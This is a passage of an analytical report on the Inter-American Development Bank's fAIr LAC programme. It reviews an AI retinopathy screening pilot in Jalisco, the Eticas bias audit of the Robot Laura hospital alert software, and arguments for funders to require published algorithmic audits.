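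The 93.5% is weak evidence that EyeArt detects advanced retinopathy, because only 54 of the 306 people had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. The other 252 had photographs that the specialists could not grade, or had lost an eye. Referring them is sensible, because nobody can rule out disease from a bad photograph, but recognising a bad photograph is a different task from recognising a diseased retina. The published figures do not show how many of the 20 missed patients were among the 54, so EyeArt could have caught anywhere from 34 (63%) to all 54 of the advanced cases.

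The same problem affects the claim that about 29% of participants arrived with a retinal condition they didn't know about. The specialists found some degree of retinopathy in 168 people, or 16%, and advanced disease in 5%. The 29% includes everyone whose photographs were ungradable, some of whom may have had healthy retinas. The six optometrists had a two-hour workshop on taking the pictures, so longer training might have reduced referrals more cheaply than better software.

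The wait for a diagnosis fell from an average of 14 days to one or two. Tejerina and colleagues credited this to cooperation with the ophthalmologists and the team's growing experience. The pilot also brought in extra staff, active recruitment and faster hospital appointments, and the published results don't compare it with clinics that had these improvements without the AI.

The team referred 241 people to the hospital for treatment, but only 129 went. Some of the others had moved or died, and some were not interested. Recruitment was also difficult. The clinics' patient lists were out of date, so doctors told people about the pilot through WhatsApp groups, phone calls and COVID-19 vaccination points. People recruited this way may differ from diabetic patients in general, so the pilot's disease rates should not be applied to the whole state.

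The pilot's ethical safeguards also came late. The state health ministry's research ethics committee had approved the protocol, but after the project began, the team realised that it had not fully settled who was legally responsible, how far patients' consent extended, or who would store and protect the data. The first consent form did not cover using patients' data in future studies, including work to improve the AI. The team revised the form and set up a committee of four experts in law, ethics, cybersecurity and governance.

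The committee secured tighter limits on access to the database. Together with an ethics council, it also persuaded the team to record patients' sex, which the doctors had not thought necessary. Two-thirds of the patients were women, but the published results do not compare EyeArt's errors for women and men.

On its page about the project, the IDB mentions weak protocols and data governance, apparently as risks. Planning began in July 2020, more than a year before the date on the handbook for project directors, so the team could not have followed the handbook from the start. It did have the principles in the 2020 note, and the team's difficulties support the note's argument that principles alone are not enough.

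The project commissioned a cost-benefit study to judge whether the screening could expand. For a hypothetical scenario with 8,000 diabetic patients at seven clinics, the study projected benefits of 324.6 million pesos and extra costs of 34.2 million over ten years. It gave the return as 9.5, which is the ratio of benefits to costs. "Return on investment" usually means the net gain per peso spent, which would be about 8.5.

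The projection's assumptions are optimistic. Each clinic would screen eight people every working day for six months, reaching 91% of the patients, but the pilot averaged five to seven a day. At six a day, the programme would reach about 68%. About 95% of the benefits come from higher productivity, because fewer people would lose their sight or have to care for someone who has. These gains depend on patients getting treatment.

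The study also compared organised AI screening with the existing system, under which it assumed only 36% of patients are screened. Much of the projected benefit would therefore come from screening more people, and a programme in which trained staff graded the photographs might achieve a good part of it. To measure how much the software itself contributes, Jalisco would have to compare two organised programmes, one with AI and one without.

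## Evidence on whether fAIr LAC changed practice and policy

The audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals which patients are likely to deteriorate, is fAIr LAC's best-documented check of a system already in wide use. By 2021 the software had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. fAIr LAC's page *LAURA* traces the software's origin to the death of a premature baby of that name from sepsis in Curitiba in 2010. The page lists the software as a fAIr LAC pilot, although it had been running since 2016, three years before the initiative began.

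The IDB commissioned the audit from Eticas, the firm Gemma Galdon Clavell founded, and lists Eticas Research and Consulting (2021) as the author in its catalogue. The auditors held their first interviews in March, while Cabrol still ran the Social Sector. The IDB's report, *Robô Laura* (2021), came out in December, two months after he moved to IDB Lab.

### How Eticas tested Robot Laura

The model was trained on about 121,000 stays at six Brazilian hospitals. It uses five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, along with the patient's age, sex, room, ward and length of stay, to give a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of dying in hospital. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

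The auditors reviewed earlier research, interviewed the company's technical staff and managers, and examined how it protected patients' data. They then tested for bias by sex and age, using 2,874 records from 2020 that the company supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. They left out seven patients under 18, which gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,346 | 1,521 |
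| Died | 235 (17.4%) | 186 (12.3%) |
| Alerts | 420 (31.2%) | 398 (26.2%) |
| Alerts for patients who died | 223 | 175 |
| Alerts for patients who survived | 197 | 223 |
| Deaths without an alert | 12 | 11 |

The 31.2% and 26.2% are alert rates, although Eticas called them predicted mortality and compared them with observed mortality of 17.4% and 12.3%. They are high mainly because the hospital chose a cautious cut-off of 0.069, which meant that a patient with a score of 7% counted as a predicted death. The software flagged 398 of the 421 patients who died (94.5%), and slightly more than half of its alerts were for patients who survived.

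Some of those "false" alarms may have been successes, because the hospital's staff were already acting on the alerts.

### The disparity ratios

The audit's most striking result concerns patients aged 18 to 39:

| | Men 18–39 | Women 18–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Died | 20 | 12 |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Alerts for patients who died | 19 (67.9%) | 11 (39.3%) |
| Deaths without an alert | 1 | 1 |

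The auditors divided each group's share of correct alerts by the share for men aged 60 or over, which was 50.3% (146 of 290). The ratio was 1.35 (67.9/50.3) for young men and 0.78 (39.3/50.3) for young women. Both ratios were outside the range the auditors treated as acceptable, 0.8 to 1.25.

Eticas concluded that the software might often underestimate young women's risk, and advised the company to warn hospitals. The ratio doesn't support that conclusion, because when fewer alerts are correct, more are false alarms, which is closer to overestimating risk. The software produced 28 alerts for 12 deaths among young women, and 28 alerts for 20 deaths among young men.

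Most of the gap comes from the lower death rate among young women. Among young patients who survived, the software wrongly flagged similar shares of men (9 of 123, or 7.3%) and women (17 of 205, or 8.3%). If its error rates for women had been exactly the same as for men, the 217 women would still have had about 11 correct alerts and 15 false ones, and only 43% of their alerts would have been right.

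Missed deaths, the comparison called equality of opportunity in the 2020 technical note, are a better test of whether the software leaves women unprotected. The software missed 1 of 12 deaths among women aged 18 to 39 (8.3%) and 4 of 52 among women aged 40 to 59 (7.7%), against 9 of 155 among men aged 60 or over (5.8%). The ratios of the women's rates to the men's are 1.43 and 1.32, both above the limit of 1.25, but one fewer missed death in each group of women would have reduced them to 0 and 0.99.

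Among all patients under 60, the software missed 5 of 64 deaths in women and 3 of 80 in men. The gap could easily be chance, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with many more records. Hospitals would have learned more from being told plainly that alerts for young women are more often false alarms and that there is too little evidence to judge the difference in missed deaths.

### What one hospital's records cannot show

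The results may not apply to the other hospitals, because the company retrains the model only where a hospital has five years of data and uses a general version elsewhere, and local staff choose their own cut-off. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year. The sample had no patients under 16. The auditors did not test for bias by race or income, although they cited a US case in which a health algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

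The audit also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether Robot Laura saves lives. The auditors summarised a small 2018 study by Kalil and colleagues, who compared 60 patients treated before and after a private hospital in Curitiba installed Robot Laura. The average interval between entries in patients' records fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time until patients received antibiotics did not change significantly.

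Eticas also found that nurses liked the system, but doctors did not regularly use its display. The company told hospitals how accurate the model was overall but not how accuracy varied between groups. It identified patients by bed number instead of name, which makes it fairly easy to work out who they are. Only 15 of the 40 hospitals had an ethics committee. Eticas recommended stronger logins, encryption, records of who had viewed the data, and a plain description of the model for staff and patients.

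In its account of the audit, the IDB writes that the company took part voluntarily and that the results informed the company's team about possible improvements, but it does not mention any changes the company then made. A company that volunteers may be more confident in its product than one that refuses, so Robot Laura is unlikely to be typical.

The bank also had ties to the company. It described the company as an ally of fAIr LAC, and the Early Warning System's *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists an IDB project that apparently involves the same firm. The bank still published findings that were awkward for the company, along with the counts readers need to check the auditors' conclusions.

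### The shortage of audits

Such openness is rare, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). The paper cites an inventory of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. Even the researchers who compiled it often could not find out whether a system was still running. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. To their knowledge, the audit of Robot Laura is still the only one of its kind in Latin America to be published in full.

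"Of its kind" here refers to second-party audits, roughly those in which an outside auditor works with the cooperation of the people responsible for the system. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires published an audit of software that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, but they worked from its published methodology. Court-ordered examinations showed that Buenos Aires had used a face-recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives to which the system was legally limited. A judge declared the system unconstitutional.

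The total of fewer than twenty is approximate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe more than a dozen assessments by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, and thirteen by Eticas in Africa and Asia, which would push the total above twenty if each were counted separately. The total also covers several continents, while the 234 covers only Latin America, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. There is still a clear shortage of assessments by any reasonable count.

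Both authors have a stake in the subject. Eticas's nonprofit arm published their paper, and its commercial arm sells audits. They disclose this, and also that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They do not mention that she sat on fAIr LAC's advisory group.

### Should funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage comes from a lack of demand, because few people will train as auditors or set up firms if nobody has to pay for an audit. The new AI safety institutes concentrate on the most advanced models rather than the software that already ranks patients or welfare applicants. The remaining source of demand is the development banks, aid agencies and foundations behind many of these projects, which can write evaluation requirements into their contracts without waiting for a law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of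 no major funder that yet makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

They ask funders to do five things:

- require independent evaluation, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people, and pay for it from the project's own budget;
- measure what happens to the people affected, with help from local communities, instead of only testing the model;
- include AI risks in the checks and evaluations that funders already carry out;
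- agree in the contract to publish the results, before anyone knows what they are;
- pay for data and tools that do not tie a country to one supplier.

Their best argument is for agreeing on publication in advance. Eticas completed two other audits that were never published, which they now describe without naming the countries or clients. One system rated millions of children for risk and had a high headline score of 0.94 for ranking them. But at the level that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the cases it was supposed to predict. A caseworker who knew only the headline score would trust the software too much.

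They also point to medicine, where the share of large, publicly funded heart trials reporting positive results fell from 57% to 8% after registration of clinical trials became mandatory. This supports rules that stop people from hiding disappointing results, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI audits are accurate.

There are some good objections. A compulsory audit can turn into a formality, as the authors acknowledge when they discuss New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Fewer than 5% of the employers the law covered published an audit, and a system could pass on average while failing a particular group. A funder's condition also has no effect on software that a ministry buys with its own money. The Robot Laura report shows that even an experienced auditor can misread a result.

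These objections are reasons to design the requirement carefully, not to drop it. The misreading of the alert figures supports publication, because anyone can find the error by checking the published tables. A sensible IDB rule would cover systems that affect people's health, income or liberty, and would require the auditor to publish the underlying counts. The auditors describe their audits as small and inexpensive, but they sell them, so the bank should get other cost estimates before it sets a budget.

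### How the bank checks the AI it funds

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also credit the bank for work during the pandemic. In 2020, Eticas checked the ethics of a group of AI systems that were candidates for IDB expansion funding. They report that the bank later made the method a permanent internal screening tool. Eticas also designed rules for contact-tracing technology in Latin America and supported one government's digital pandemic response. The screening drew on an ethics framework that Eticas had helped the bank develop in 2018 and 2019, so the IDB was working on AI ethics before fAIr LAC's public launch.

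If this account is right, the screening tool is one of the clearer changes in the bank's own practice. But the evidence comes from the firm that did the work, and because the tool is internal, outsiders can't see how often it has stopped or changed a project. Screening also happens before a system expands, so it can't replace an audit of how the system later treats people.

IDB Lab has gone further. It assesses the risks of applicants' AI tools and then sets requirements based on the results, according to the IDB Group's 2025 AI framework. This turns part of the 2020 note's advice into a procedure with consequences for funding, but the framework describes it in a footnote that does not list the requirements or mention outside auditors. Another footnote reports that IDB Lab had approved a project to support an industry-led certification standard for responsible AI, an idea Cabrol and colleagues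 had proposed five years earlier.

In the same framework, the bank describes algorithmic audits as vital for judging whether a system works and for preventing unintended harm. In its article on Robot Laura, the bank goes further and calls for audits to be required for AI that directly affects people's well-being. A rule requiring such audits for AI funded by its own loans would show that the bank was committed to this position.

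### From one department to the whole bank

fAIr LAC has had more visible influence inside the IDB. In its announcement of fAIr LAC+, the IDB (2023) promised governments a single place to get advice, training and tools. The new phase would help them write regulations, adopt technology and build skills. It would also run trials of rules as well as software, and set up a network of AI research centres. These were plans, so the announcement is evidence of the bank's ambitions but not of results.

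By January 2025 the IDB Group had decided to coordinate AI work across the whole group through fAIr LAC+. The initiative had started in one department with a grant of about half a million dollars and was now part of the institution's strategy. Cabrol and Cristina Pombo both contributed to the framework, which gives it some continuity with the early years, but the document does not show what either of them wrote.

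The framework mentions more than 80 projects across the bank that use or support AI. That figure comes from a first survey of all the bank's sectors, so it is not a count of fAIr LAC's achievements. The framework also dates fAIr LAC's launch to April 2019, the month of the founding grant, although the public launch came later that year.

### Influence on governments

The evidence of influence outside the bank is much weaker. In its summary of fAIr LAC's achievements in the framework, the IDB Group listed studies of good practice, greater awareness of biased data, and help with pilots, but did not name a law or national strategy. This does not prove that fAIr LAC had no effect on governments, because advice can shape a policy without anyone acknowledging it. The bank could show an effect by pointing to a ministry that made one of fAIr LAC's checklists compulsory, or a purchasing rule that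 borrowed its wording.

The bank wrote that countries in the region still needed to turn principles into clear policies, and that many national strategies were well-meant but vague. Of its 26 borrowing countries, 17 had passed data-protection laws, but only five had specific provisions on automated decisions. Few companies in the region had adopted ethical practices, and AI projects were still hard to expand beyond the pilot stage. In 2020, Cabrol and colleagues had described much the same gap between principles and practice. A small programme could hardly have closed that gap in five years, but the bank's diagnosis rules out any large effect across the region.

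UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a more visible role than fAIr LAC in setting common principles. All its member countries adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and it has since assessed how ready several of them are to apply it. In October 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI at a meeting that Chile organised with UNESCO and CAF, another development bank. fAIr LAC+ came out the following month.

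Judging fAIr LAC by counting signatures would be unfair, because it offered governments tools and pilots rather than a text to sign. Its work could also complement UNESCO's, since a ministry that has accepted UNESCO's principles still needs a way to check a model. But a government's commitment to ethical AI is not, on its own, evidence of the IDB's influence, because it may reflect UNESCO's instead.

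In a more recent IDB paper, *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, Levy Yeyati (2025) gives fAIr LAC a supporting role as one of three IDB platforms that could bring governments, companies and experts together to discuss regulation. The paper comes from a different department, and its views are the author's own. He suggests that countries begin with public registers of AI systems, clauses in purchasing contracts and basic incident reporting, then add certification and compulsory audits once governments have the staff and skills to handle them.

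This order resembles the one Cabrol and colleagues proposed, with easier measures first and stricter ones later. It also seems to conflict with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's view that auditors will appear only once somebody requires audits. Levy Yeyati has good reason to be cautious about national laws. He reports that 70% of the region's countries have no public body in charge of data and 83% have no inventory of the data they hold, and a regulator in that position would struggle to enforce an audit law.

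But the IDB could enforce an audit clause in a loan without a national regulator, by withholding money if the borrower refused access. Governments could learn from those audits before writing their own laws, and local auditors would have paid work in the meantime.
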